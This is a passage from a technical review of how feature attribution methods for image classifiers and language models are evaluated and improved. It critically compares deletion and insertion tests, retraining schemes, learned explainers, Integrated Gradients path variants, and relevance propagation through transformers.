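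Two checks favour AIM. A random ranking should give the same curve whether the evaluator starts from the top or the bottom of the ranking, and the gap between the two curves was generally closer to zero with AIM than with the other fills. With a good fill, the attribution methods should also rank similarly in both directions. AIM gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and type of feature, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeros, though it led in only 5 of the 9 image combinations. Hsieh and colleagues caution that consistency doesn't prove a fill unbiased.

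AIM probably has its own bias. The attack can move each feature by up to ε in whichever direction lowers the prediction most. In a linear model, replacing a feature with its adversarial value therefore lowers the output by ε times the absolute value of its weight, so the absolute gradient ranks the features perfectly. Replacing the feature with zero lowers the output by the weight times the feature's value, which favours Integrated Gradients. The table roughly fits this. A gradient method that ignores the sign does best in four of the six rows with AIM, and a form of Integrated Gradients does best in three of the six with zeros.

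AIM also assumes that copying part of an attack neutralises the evidence in those features, even though the algorithm optimised all the changes together. It comes closer to measuring how easily an attacker could change the prediction through certain features than to measuring what would happen without them. Both are worth measuring, but an attribution that does well on one may do badly on the other.

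For language models, *ICE* (2026) takes the simpler precaution of comparing the effect of altering the tokens an explanation selects with the effect of altering randomly chosen tokens in the same way. This cancels the effect of unusual inputs as long as the two altered inputs are about equally unusual for the model.

### Retraining on the features that remain

Retraining is another way to deal with strange inputs. Hooker and colleagues' ROAR test removes the top-ranked features from every image and trains a new network on the altered images. Many popular attribution methods did no better than random on this test. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), trace much of this result to features with negative scores. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so strongly negative features stay in the image, and the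 new network can learn from them.

Such features may even be part of the object being classified. Suppose a wing raises a network's raw score for "kite" by 1 and its raw score for "hawk" by 2. If these are the only classes and their scores were equal before, the probability of "kite" falls from 50% to about 27%. The wing therefore gets a negative attribution for "kite" and is not removed, so the retrained network can still use it as a clue. When Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the features in order of absolute score instead, accuracy in their example was 6% lower than after random removal.

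Their main proposal reverses the test. An evaluator trains on only the top-ranked features, so high accuracy now indicates a good attribution. To save time, a version called KAFT-C starts from the original network and adjusts only its last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining. A companion test removes features in order of absolute score and adjusts the last layer in the same way. The final score is the area between the two accuracy curves.

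In ROAR tests on three small image datasets with 90% of features removed, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients again all did worse than random scores. Integrated Gradients did best of the three on one dataset and worst on another. When the evaluators kept the top-ranked features instead of removing them, Integrated Gradients came first on every dataset. On ImageNet, its final score for ResNet50 was 21.5, compared with 9.6 for SmoothGrad and 2.8 for the gradient. For Swin, a transformer, Integrated Gradients scored 3.3 and SmoothGrad 14.4. A combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored about 30 on both networks.

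Adjusting only the last layer keeps the evaluation close to the original network, but the frozen layers still process images with most of their pixels missing, so their representations may be unreliable. The shape of the kept area can also reveal the class, a problem Hsieh and colleagues mention for masking tests in general. If an attribution outlines a bird, a newly trained network may learn to recognise the outline without using the pixels inside it.

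Cai and colleagues also judge their tests partly by whether the results match theory, which leads them to expect Integrated Gradients to win. But Integrated Gradients measures effects relative to a reference input, and the tests replace removed parts of the input with that same reference. Cai and colleagues argue that this is the right way to evaluate a method that depends on a reference, but it gives Integrated Gradients an advantage over methods without one. Its wins are therefore weak evidence that the tests are sound. Its failure on Swin is more informative because it happened despite this advantage.

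### Learning to rank pixels for the tests

If the deletion and insertion curves measure faithfulness, the most direct way to improve an explanation is to search for the pixel ranking with the best curves. But the areas under both curves depend only on the order of the pixels. A small change in the scores usually leaves that order unchanged, so the areas provide no useful gradient for training.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, get around this with soft ranks. Their method, AHA, trains a separate network to produce attributions for one particular classifier:

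1. The explainer network scores every pixel, and AHA averages the scores within the cells of a grid.
2. AHA compares each cell's score with evenly spaced target values for first place, second place and so on, and adds random noise.
3. It rescales the resulting table until every row and column sums to 1. A cell can now be, say, 70% in first place and 30% in second.
4. Adding up a cell's shares of the first k places shows how strongly it belongs to the top k. AHA blends the image with the fill in that proportion.
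5. The classifier processes the blended images, and training adjusts the explainer to lower the deletion area and raise the insertion area.

Once trained, the explainer produces an explanation in one pass. It can then be updated for a few steps on the image being explained. Schinagl and colleagues tested AHA on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged the results over black, grey and blurred fills. The table shows results for the predicted class with ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

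| Method | Deletion area | Insertion area | Difference | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 0.547 |
| TIS, which removes subsets of patches | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.016 |
| MDA, which optimises patch order for each image | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | 13.645 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.369 | 0.251 |
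| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.212 | 0.014 |

Training took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs, so AHA takes less total time than MDA once it has produced roughly 1,200 explanations. Each new classifier needs its own explainer.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) takes a similar approach with Ra-NEM, which trains an explainer that reads the classifier's internal representations of the image. In each training step, Ra-NEM draws a random number k, adds noise to the explainer's pixel scores and keeps the k highest-scoring pixels. It fills in the rest with zeros, a blurred image or noise, chosen at random. A smooth approximation of the pixel selection supplies the gradient, and the explainer learns to keep the predicted class's probability high for every k.

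Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 images for each of four classifiers and tested it on 1,000 others. Its insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494, compared with 0.423 for NEMt, an earlier method of the same family, 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It took 0.004 seconds per image, while RISE took nearly 13. Ra-NEM ranked first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG16, an older convolutional network, where RISE scored 0.139 higher. Møller and colleagues suggest that Ra-NEM sometimes picks the wrong area because it predicts a ranking without testing any alterations to the image it explains.

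Ra-NEM's training only keeps the top-ranked pixels. Møller and colleagues treat this as equivalent to optimising deletion, but the deletion curve in their derivation removes the least important pixels first, which makes it the insertion curve in reverse. Removing the most important pixels first is a different test, and a ranking can do well on one test and badly on the other. One of their ResNet50 results is more relevant to this second test. Following Ra-NEM's ranking, an evaluator had to replace 16.8% of the input on average to change the predicted class, compared with 24.2% for RISE.

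Even a perfect optimiser may not find the best k pixels for every k, because it has to produce a single ranking. Suppose pixel x₁ alone gives an output of 1, while x₂ and x₃ give 5 together and nothing separately. The best single pixel is x₁ and the best pair is x₂ and x₃, so no ranking can be right for both k = 1 and k = 2. Møller and colleagues acknowledge that real models often behave like this, but argue that any method that presents a single map has the same limitation.

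They also checked whether Ra-NEM's lead depended on the fill. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, it beat RISE by 0.429 to 0.266 with noise, 0.466 to 0.267 with zeros and 0.261 to 0.198 with blur, a much smaller lead. But Ra-NEM was trained with these same three fills, so a fill not used in training would be a better test.

### When a high score comes from a changed computation

Zhang and Mcmillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimised an insertion curve as precisely as possible to see whether the results would make sense as explanations. For each image, their method, FEI, runs a new search at five levels, from 90% of the pixels kept down to 10%. At each level it searches for the soft mask that gives the predicted class the highest probability, using a plain colour as the fill. A pixel's attribution is its average value across the five masks.

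Without further constraints, the maps had the highest insertion scores in all the experiments, but they looked like noise. To find out why, Zhang and Mcmillan gave FEI completely black images. A black image mixed with a plain colour contains only the shape of the mask, so there should be nothing to explain. Yet FEI produced attributions for 93% to 98% of the black images on four convolutional networks. The optimiser had evidently created patterns that raised the networks' score for a class.

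FEI therefore constrains the network's activations, the values its internal units produce, by blocking updates during the search that would push them away from their values on the original image. One version blocks changes in both directions, while a looser one only prevents inactive units from becoming active. Both reduced the share of black images with attributions to 0.4% or less. A version that prevented decreases but allowed increases still failed on about 94% of black images with AlexNet and 95% with VGG16. On those two networks, the false evidence therefore depended on activity that the original image had not caused.

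The next table gives their results for ResNet50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. The last column is the mean squared difference between the last feature layer's activations for the original and altered images, so lower is better.

| Method | Insertion area | Deletion area | Difference | Activation change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEI without constraints | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.642 | 1.494 |
| FEI, inactive units stay inactive | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.533 | 0.415 |
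| FEI, no changes in either direction | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.469 | 0.412 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.424 | 0.505 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.355 | 0.588 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.089 | 0.817 |

Unconstrained FEI has the worst deletion area of any method they tested on this network, where the optimiser only tried to improve insertion. An evaluator who combined both curves in the usual way, by subtracting one area from the other, would still rank it first here. The same is true for three of the four combinations of network and dataset in the study. The measure that Møller and colleagues and Schinagl and colleagues use to compare methods can therefore rank maps that draw false evidence above others.

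The optimised rankings can still be correct answers to a narrow question, such as which tenth of the pixels, shown on a grey background, would best preserve a prediction. The insertion curve measures that directly, so a mask that preserves the prediction is a correct answer even if it looks noisy. But most people who read an attribution want to know what the network used in the original image. For them the curve is a proxy, and the black images show that an optimiser can raise the score without finding anything the network used.

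Zhang and Mcmillan acknowledge that preserving activations is a proxy too. Removing an irrelevant object from the background should change some activations, even if the explanation is perfect. The constrained versions of FEI also do well on activation change partly because they limit it directly. Results differed on a second measure, the cosine similarity between activations, where Integrated Gradients scored worse than unconstrained FEI on both VGG16 and ResNet50. The results on black images are stronger evidence for the constraints because the right answer is known for those images.

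AHA and Ra-NEM may be less prone to drawing false evidence, since one explainer has to work for many images and can't search for a new pattern for each one. As a further precaution, Schinagl and colleagues had AHA rank cells of at least 8 by 8 pixels during training, changed the size and position of the grid at random, and penalised isolated peaks. They also checked AHA on tests it had not been trained on. On ROAD, which fills gaps by noisy interpolation, AHA scored 0.555, ahead of TIS at 0.543 and MDA at 0.498. On a test that takes account of the sizes of the attribution scores, MDA beat AHA by 0.497 to 0.471. These checks cover AHA without refinement. They matter more for the refined version, which again optimises the score for each image separately.

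In another experiment, Schinagl and colleagues used an explainer trained for ViT-B/32, a transformer with larger patches, to explain ViT-B/16. Its insertion area minus its deletion area was 0.650, lower than the 0.715 of the explainer trained for ViT-B/16 but higher than the 0.624 that MDA reached by optimising on ViT-B/16 itself. They reason that networks that classify an image correctly tend to rely on the same parts of the object. That may well be true, but it also means that an explainer can score highly with little information about the particular network. A map that only outlined the main object might do nearly as well.

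Without refinement, AHA predicts an attribution from the image and the class using what it learned in training, and does not run the classifier. Schinagl and colleagues tested the effect of this by fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on ImageNet after adding a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses. The fine-tuned network recognised every sunglasses image that had the circle. The explainer, trained on the original network, at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed this shortcut. Over up to five refinement steps with the fine-tuned network, the attribution moved towards the circle. Anyone who updates a classifier therefore has to retrain or refine its explainer too, because the old explainer will keep producing plausible maps based on the previous network.

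## Integrated Gradients with different paths and reference inputs

Integrated Gradients uses the classifier's own gradients, so it needs no separately trained explainer. It averages these gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the actual input. If the reference is a black image, the points along this line are darkened copies of the input image. Some of these copies look like nothing in the training data, and erratic gradients there add speckle to the attribution map. The scores also depend on the reference. The formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and its reference value, so a black pixel always scores zero against a black reference, however much the classifier relies on it.

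### Saturation and the choice of path

A model saturates when its output stops responding to further changes in the input. Take a model with one feature,

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(x − 0.2)))

with an input of 1 and a reference of 0. The output climbs from 0.02 to 0.98 by x = 0.4 and then barely moves. Integrated Gradients recovers the whole rise of 0.98, which the plain gradient would miss, but about 120 of 200 evenly spaced steps fall on the plateau.

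Those steps are harmless here because their gradients are almost zero. But in a network that takes thousands of pixels as input, the output can stay flat while individual pixels have large gradients of opposite sign. Their contributions cancel in the total but still add noise to each pixel's score. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) traces one such path, and the prediction hardly changes over most of it, then changes sharply near the reference.

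Other paths could avoid the noisy stretches. For any path γ from the reference to the input, the score of feature i is

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ [∂f/∂xᵢ at γ(α)] · (dγᵢ/dα) dα

Every such path satisfies completeness, so the path makes no difference when there is only one feature. With several features, the path determines how the contribution of their interactions is divided among them. In the model f = x₁ + 2·x₂ + 3·x₁·x₂, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives x₁ a score of 2.5 and x₂ a score of 3.5. Raising x₁ first gives scores of 1 and 5, and raising x₂ first gives 4 and 2. Changing the path can therefore change the scores even in a model with no noise.

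The table sorts the main repairs by what they change.

| Method | What it changes | What the scores add up to | Cost compared with Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | Reference: averages over many | Output minus average output at the references | One run per reference, often with fewer steps |
| Path-Sampled IG | Reference: averages over points on the line | Output minus average output along the line | Same number of gradients |
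| Guided IG | Path: moves low-gradient features first | Output minus output at the reference | Same number, but not in parallel |
| Blur IG | Path and reference: sharpens a blurred copy | Output minus output for the blurred copy | Same number, plus the blurring |
| Spectral IG | Path: adds strong patterns first | Output minus output at the reference | Same number, about 16% more time |
| Manifold methods | Path: stays among generated images | Difference between the outputs for two rebuilt images | Needs a generative model |
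| FRInGe | Space: follows a path of predictions | Output minus output at the endpoint it reaches | 5 to 22 times the time |
| IDGI and entropy-regularised IG | How features share each step's change | Output minus output at the reference | Same number, 19% to 25% more time |

The sums hold exactly only for exact integrals, except in the last row, where they hold for any number of steps.

### Averaging over reference inputs

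Expected Gradients draws references from the data and averages the resulting scores. On the data from the earlier SHAP example, where x₁ and x₂ agree in 80% of the rows, the small model's scores are 1.4 and 1.9, the same as SHAP gives with the marginal average. The user has to pick a dataset instead of a single reference, and the scores explain how the prediction differs from the average prediction on that dataset.

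Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, instead average the scores over references spread evenly along the straight line. They prove that this equals a single run in which the gradient at fraction α of the path has weight α, so the averaging needs no extra gradients. The small model's scores become 1.5 and 2. They add up to 3.5, which is the model's output of 6 minus its average output of 2.5 along the line.

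They also prove that random noise in the gradients then causes only a third as much variance in the scores. Simulations with three simple formulas gave variance ratios between 0.334 and 0.339. But the weights also shrink the scores. For a linear model, every score halves while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its original value, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the scores. The method does even worse with the saturating model above, whose score falls from 0.98 to 0.20 because the largest weights are on the plateau.

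### Paths that avoid noisy or unrealistic images

Guided IG builds its path by moving only the features with the smallest gradients at each step, to avoid regions where the output changes erratically. If it moved one feature at a time in the small model, it would move x₁ first, because the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The scores would be 1 for x₁ and 5 for x₂, because x₂ would get the whole interaction just for moving last.

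Manifold methods are meant to keep every image on the path realistic. They use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. Enhanced IG follows a straight line through those numbers, while Manifold IG searches for the shortest route, measuring distance by how much the rebuilt image changes. Both depend on how well the autoencoder has learned the data, and the rebuilt image at the end of the path may differ from the image the user wants to explain.

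Spectral IG, from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, needs no generative model. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the reference from the image, treating each colour channel as a table of numbers.
2. Apply singular value decomposition, which splits the table into simple patterns. Each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, and its singular value σ gives its strength.
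3. Give pattern i a starting point on the path, sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁), where σ₁ belongs to the strongest pattern. Fade it in steadily from sᵢ to sᵢ + ω.
4. Rebuild the image at each of 200 steps, multiply the gradient by the change in each pixel, and add up the results.

The setting ω controls how much the patterns overlap as they fade in, and ω = 1 gives the straight line. At the default of 0.4, the strongest pattern fades in over the first 40% of the path, one half as strong fades in between 30% and 70%, and the weakest fades in over the last 40%. For a given number of patterns, the strongest ones reproduce the image with the smallest squared error. Kim and colleagues point out that this justifies the order in which the path adds patterns but doesn't guarantee faithful scores.

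Spectral IG was compared with nine other methods on three classifiers (ResNet18, VGG16 and InceptionV3) and three datasets (ImageNet, pet breeds and flower species). It had the highest insertion area minus deletion area in seven of the nine classifier-dataset combinations. The two exceptions both used ResNet18. On pets, Blur IG scored 0.546 and Spectral IG 0.521. On flowers, Spectral IG scored lower than both Blur IG and SAMP, which searches for a path that concentrates the scores on a few pixels. On deletion alone, Spectral IG ranked first in only three combinations, and Blur IG in five.

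Kim and colleagues also ran the ROAD test on ImageNet. Spectral IG did best on all three networks, though its lead over Blur IG on InceptionV3 was small (0.310 to 0.303). They also measured how much the maps overlap with boxes drawn around the objects, which is weak evidence of faithfulness. They write that Spectral IG ranks first on two networks, but in their table Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), which follows adversarial changes to the image, does better on both VGG16 and InceptionV3.

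Their most revealing experiment changed the reference. It used 500 ImageNet images and ResNet18, and the table gives insertion area minus deletion area.

| Reference input | Integrated Gradients | Guided IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Mean colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy of the image | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

With a black reference, Spectral IG scores more than twice as high as Integrated Gradients. Its lead almost disappears with a blurred reference, and it scores lower than Guided IG when the reference is the mean colour. Kim and colleagues reasonably take the small spread of Spectral IG's scores across references as a sign of robustness, but the table also shows that simply using a reference other than black gives much of the gain.

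The schedule may explain this. In most photographs, the strongest pattern mainly captures overall brightness and is much stronger than the others. Patterns less than a third as strong start only after it is complete. Spectral IG therefore probably spends the first part of the path building a smooth image of about the right brightness, which then serves as a better reference for the remaining patterns. When ω rose from 0.5 to 0.6, so that the weakest patterns started before the strongest was complete, the score on pets with ResNet18 dropped from 0.518 to 0.363. Integrated Gradients scored slightly higher, at 0.379, so the drop can't be entirely due to the path becoming more like a straight line.

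The order of the patterns also has little meaning outside images. On film reviews with DistilBERT, Spectral IG scored 0.223 at its default setting, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.272.

### Following a path of predictions

FRInGe avoids choosing a reference image. It specifies an uninformative prediction instead, and searches for a series of images that leads there:

1. Record the classifier's probabilities for the image, and set the target at equal probabilities for all classes, or 0.1% each for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.
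2. Take the square root of each probability. This places every possible prediction on a sphere, since the squares add up to 1. Mark evenly spaced waypoints along the shortest arc from the current prediction to the target.
3. Find a change v to the image that moves the prediction towards the next waypoint, by solving (G + λI + γ₁LᵀL)·v = g + γ₂LᵀL·x. Here x is the current image and g is the gradient of its mismatch with the waypoint. G measures how strongly a change to the image would alter the predicted probabilities, λ discourages large changes, and the terms with L favour smooth changes and smooth images.
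4. Subtract v from the image, after shrinking it if it would change the prediction or the pixels too much.
5. Multiply the gradient of the class's raw score by the change in each pixel, add up the results over all steps, and reverse the sign because the path began at the image.

FRInGe's path may stop short of its target. On ResNet-50, even without the limit on pixel changes, the final prediction was on average about as concentrated as an even spread over 88 of the 1,000 classes. The limit tends to leave the prediction further from the target. In theory, FRInGe satisfies completeness, meaning that its scores add up to the difference in output between the original image and the endpoint, but large steps make the sum inaccurate. With the limit on, the average error was about 1% of that difference on ResNet-18 and 42% on ResNet-50.

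Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six networks, using 1,001 ImageNet images. Besides insertion and deletion, they used Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which also checks whether the share of total attribution restored so far matches the recovery in the network's confidence. FRInGe beat all ten methods on the insertion version of this measure for five networks, and on the deletion version for three. Blur IG had the best ordinary insertion and deletion areas of the ten on every network, and beat FRInGe on both. They acknowledge that the tests may favour Blur IG because they replaced pixels with blurred ones. But they also tuned FRInGe's settings for each network partly on insertion and deletion, using some of the test images.

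The table shows their results for ResNet-18. FRInGe-B is a version that takes less compute and uses only the probability of the explained class against that of all other classes combined.

| Method | Magnitude score, insertion | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRInGe-B | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.095 |
| FRInGe | 0.597 | 0.492 | 0.130 |
| Blur IG | 0.577 | 0.563 | 0.096 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.488 | 0.477 | 0.122 |
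| Integrated Gradients | 0.443 | 0.415 | 0.178 |
| FRInGe without smoothing | 0.399 | 0.347 | 0.207 |

Without smoothing, FRInGe had a lower magnitude score than Integrated Gradients on five of the six networks. It also did slightly worse than a simpler version that follows the same kind of waypoints with ordinary gradients, on all six networks. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the image-specific smoothing, which favors smooth images, and the geometry of predictions seems to add little without it.

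FRInGe is also slow. On ResNet-18 it can use up to 126 waypoints, and each may need about 25 calculations that each take roughly as much computation as a gradient. The total can exceed 3,000, compared with 300 gradients for Integrated Gradients in the timing test. An explanation took 55 seconds on ResNet-18 and 319 seconds on ResNet-152, compared with 3 and 15 seconds for Integrated Gradients.

### Sharing each step's change differently

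IDGI (Important Direction Gradient Integration) and entropy-regularised IG keep the straight line. At each step they measure the change in output and divide it among the features. With gᵢ as the gradient for feature i, the shares are

IDGI: gᵢ² / Σ gⱼ²

Entropy-regularised IG: exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) introduced the second rule in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. It makes the shares as even as possible for a required level of average squared gradient. They recommend setting the temperature τ, which controls how even the shares are, to 3. The shares add up to 1 at every step, so the scores always add up to the full change in output. In the small model, IDGI gives scores of about 2.04 and 3.96, and the new method gives about 0.69 and 5.31.

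Squaring the gradients, as IDGI does, discards their signs. For the model 2·x₁ − x₂, at (1, 1) with a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 2 and −1. IDGI gives 0.8 and 0.2, so x₂ gets a positive score even though it lowers the output. Myana and colleagues tried restoring the signs in their own method. The maps then overlapped more with the objects in the images but did worse on every fidelity measure for all six networks.

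Entropy-regularised IG has a more serious problem, because it gives some attribution even to features whose gradient is zero. For the model f = x₁, which doesn't use x₂, it scores x₁ at about 0.58 and x₂ at about 0.42 for the input (1, 1). Multiplying the output by 10 makes the score for x₂ practically zero, so the explanation depends on the units of the output. IDGI gives x₂ a score of zero in both cases.

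Myana and colleagues tested six networks on ImageNet with 200 steps and a black reference image. The new method was only 0.44% better on average than the best comparison method on three fidelity measures: insertion, deletion, and an accuracy curve for images gradually restored from a blur. On pet images it was 0.40% worse. IDGI was usually the closest competitor, so existing methods already provided most of the improvement over Integrated Gradients.

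The reported gains in stability are far larger, about 55-fold on average over the next-best method. But two of the three stability measures use the absolute change in the scores, which is small whenever the scores are small and even. On ResNet101, the method's noise estimate corresponds to a fine-scale variation of about 4 × 10⁻⁹. By comparison, splitting an output increase of 0.5 equally among the image's 50,176 pixels would give each about 10⁻⁵. This suggests that many of the maps are close to an equal split, with differences between pixels that are visible only after the maps are rescaled for display.

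The third measure divides the change by the overall size of the scores, and the new method still did much better on ResNet101, with 1.07 compared to 12.5 for Blur IG. But an equal split would also do well on this measure, since its scores change only when the total does. So the stability results don't show that the method finds the important pixels more reliably.

### How the same methods rank in different studies

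Each of these papers reports a new method that beats plain Integrated Gradients on most of its tests. The papers also evaluate some of the same older methods, which makes it possible to check the tests themselves. The table gives the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve on ImageNet, and values are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Kim and colleagues, ResNet18 | Martino and Tschiatschek, ResNet-18 | Martino and Tschiatschek, ResNet-101 | Myana and colleagues, ResNet101 |
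|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.467 | 0.528 | −0.120 |
| SmoothGrad | – | 0.355 | 0.459 | −0.331 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.301 | 0.359 | −0.195 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.237 | 0.292 | 0.007 |
| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.290 | – |
| AGI | 0.164 | 0.135 | 0.196 | – |

In both of the first two studies, Blur IG ranks first and Guided IG beats Integrated Gradients, while Manifold IG is no better, or only barely better, than the straight-line path. Either the autoencoders were too crude, or unrealistic images on the path matter less than researchers usually assume.

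On ResNet-101, the rankings in the last two columns are almost reversed, with SmoothGrad well ahead of Integrated Gradients in one study and far behind it in the other. The studies also conflict on other networks. Guided IG and SmoothGrad beat Integrated Gradients on both insertion and deletion for all six networks in Martino and Tschiatschek's study, but did worse than it on deletion for all six in Myana and colleagues' study.

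The studies used different trained weights and test procedures, and how they handled the sign of the scores may matter most. Martino and Tschiatschek ranked pixels by absolute score. Myana and colleagues describe removing pixels in descending order of score, which would leave those with strongly negative scores until last. That would hurt SmoothGrad in particular, because the sign of a gradient indicates only whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, not whether the pixel currently supports the prediction.

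Myana and colleagues' results suggest that SmoothGrad may be better than its insertion scores indicate. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds built from separate parts, they compared each part's score with the effect of removing that part. SmoothGrad's scores agreed best with these effects on two of three networks, although it had the worst insertion scores on all six ImageNet networks.

No repair is consistently best across these studies. IDGI has the best record against plain Integrated Gradients for the compute it uses. It did better in 32 of 33 fidelity comparisons on ImageNet and pet images, with the same number of gradient evaluations. However, all 33 come from one study that used a black reference, and the other two image studies did not include IDGI. For an image classifier, a mean-colour or blurred reference is a sensible first change, because it adds no gradient evaluations and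 nearly doubled the score of Integrated Gradients in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

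## Token attribution in transformers and language models

For a language model, the features are tokens, and the output to explain is usually the probability of the next token or its logit, the raw score from which the model calculates that probability. A 500-token answer involves 500 predictions, each with its own attribution. With 300 gradients per prediction, Integrated Gradients would need 150,000 gradients to explain the whole answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one backward pass per prediction.

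### Passing relevance back through a transformer

LRP starts at the output, whose relevance is its own value, and works back to the input. At each layer, it divides the relevance of each result among the numbers that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. For a sum z = a + b, the rule is

R(a) = a · R(z) / (a + b + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a = 3, b = 1 and z has a relevance of 8, then a receives 6 and b receives 2. The total stays the same, a property known as conservation. If every layer conserves relevance, the token scores add up to the output.

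This rule suits layers that multiply their inputs by fixed weights and add up the results. Transformers also use attention, where each token collects information from others. The model calculates a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys and uses softmax to turn the results into weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies the values by these weights and adds them up.

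The attention weights and the values both depend on the input, and the rule for sums doesn't specify how to divide the relevance of their product between them. The small model f = x₁ + 2·x₂ + 3·x₁·x₂ has the same problem at (1, 1). Its three terms receive relevances of 1, 2 and 3, and both features contribute to the third term. If each feature received all 3, the scores would add up to more than the output, as the plain gradient scores do.

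Relevance is hard to pass back through softmax because two comparison scores of 0 produce weights of ½ each, and no proportional rule can pass relevance from ½ back to 0. A score of 0.01 is hardly better, since the rule would have to multiply it by about 50. Normalisation layers lose relevance because they divide a token's vector by its overall size. Doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient times the input sums to zero.

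The usual fix for normalisation is to treat the divisor as a constant. A method can treat the attention weights as constants too, but then no relevance reaches the queries and keys, which determine where the model attends. AttnLRP (Reduan Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) instead propagates relevance through the attention weights. It gives each factor of a product half of the relevance, which in the small model produces scores of 2.5 and 3.5, the same as the Shapley values. For softmax, it uses a linear approximation around the actual comparison scores. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes this approximation as stable but not conservative. Some relevance goes to its constant term and never reaches a token.

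### Relevance that belongs to positions

*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) identified another leak in earlier LRP methods, which gave relevance only to the tokens' own vectors and not to their positions. If a in the example above came from the token and b from its position, these methods would lose the 2 units that belong to b. Transformers need position information because attention alone treats tokens as an unordered set. Some add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Others, including the LLaMA models, rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position.

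Bakish and colleagues add this relevance to the token's score. For models that rotate queries and keys, they take half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key in every layer. They then sum only the positive contributions, so the final scores no longer add up to the output, even though the rules for passing relevance back conserve it.

The table shows errors from a test that builds up a text from its most relevant tokens. Lower is better.

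| Model and task | AttnLRP | Position only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, film reviews | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, multiple-choice questions | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, next word on Wikipedia | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

The 51% improvement that the paper reports on Tiny-LLaMA is for the position-only version. The combined method reduced the error by 39%. In a second test, which prunes the text, its error on Tiny-LLaMA was slightly higher than AttnLRP's (4.08 against 4.03).

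"Positional" is a misleading name for this part of the score, because a rotated query or key also contains the token's content. The relevance of the query or key therefore partly reflects which tokens the model attended to. This helps show why the positional part alone can explain a film review so well.

The way the method adds up relevance also matters. When Bakish and colleagues stopped collecting positive contributions separately for each layer, the combined method did worse than AttnLRP on three of four measures for LLaMA-2. For image classifiers, the combined method was better at finding patches that the classifier could do without, but AttnLRP did better in three of six comparisons when the evaluators masked the most relevant patches first.

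### HETA

HETA (Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution) is for models that generate text one token at a time. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score each earlier token i as

Aᵢ = Mᵢ · (β·Sᵢ + γ·Iᵢ)

M measures attention flow. HETA follows the attention paths from token i to the position of the prediction, gives more weight to tokens with large value vectors, and scales the results to sum to 1. S measures curvature, using second derivatives of the predicted token's log-probability. The term I measures information gain, which is how much the probabilities for the next token change when HETA masks token i. Both β and γ are 0.5 in the main experiments.

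HETA includes curvature to address the zero-gradient problem, which also motivated Integrated Gradients. Pramanik and colleagues give the example of a function that stays at 0 until x₁ + x₂ exceeds 2. At (0, 0), its gradient and second derivatives are all zero, so curvature doesn't help. Curvature would help at a peak or a valley, where the function bends although its slope is zero.

The curvature term may also miss interactions between tokens. For 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, the full table of second derivatives has over 4 trillion entries, so HETA estimates what it needs using random vectors. As written, the estimate uses only derivatives within each token's own vector. In the small model those are all zero, and the interaction appears only in the mixed derivative, which is 3. M, S and I are also never negative, so a HETA score can't show whether a token made the prediction more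 or less likely.

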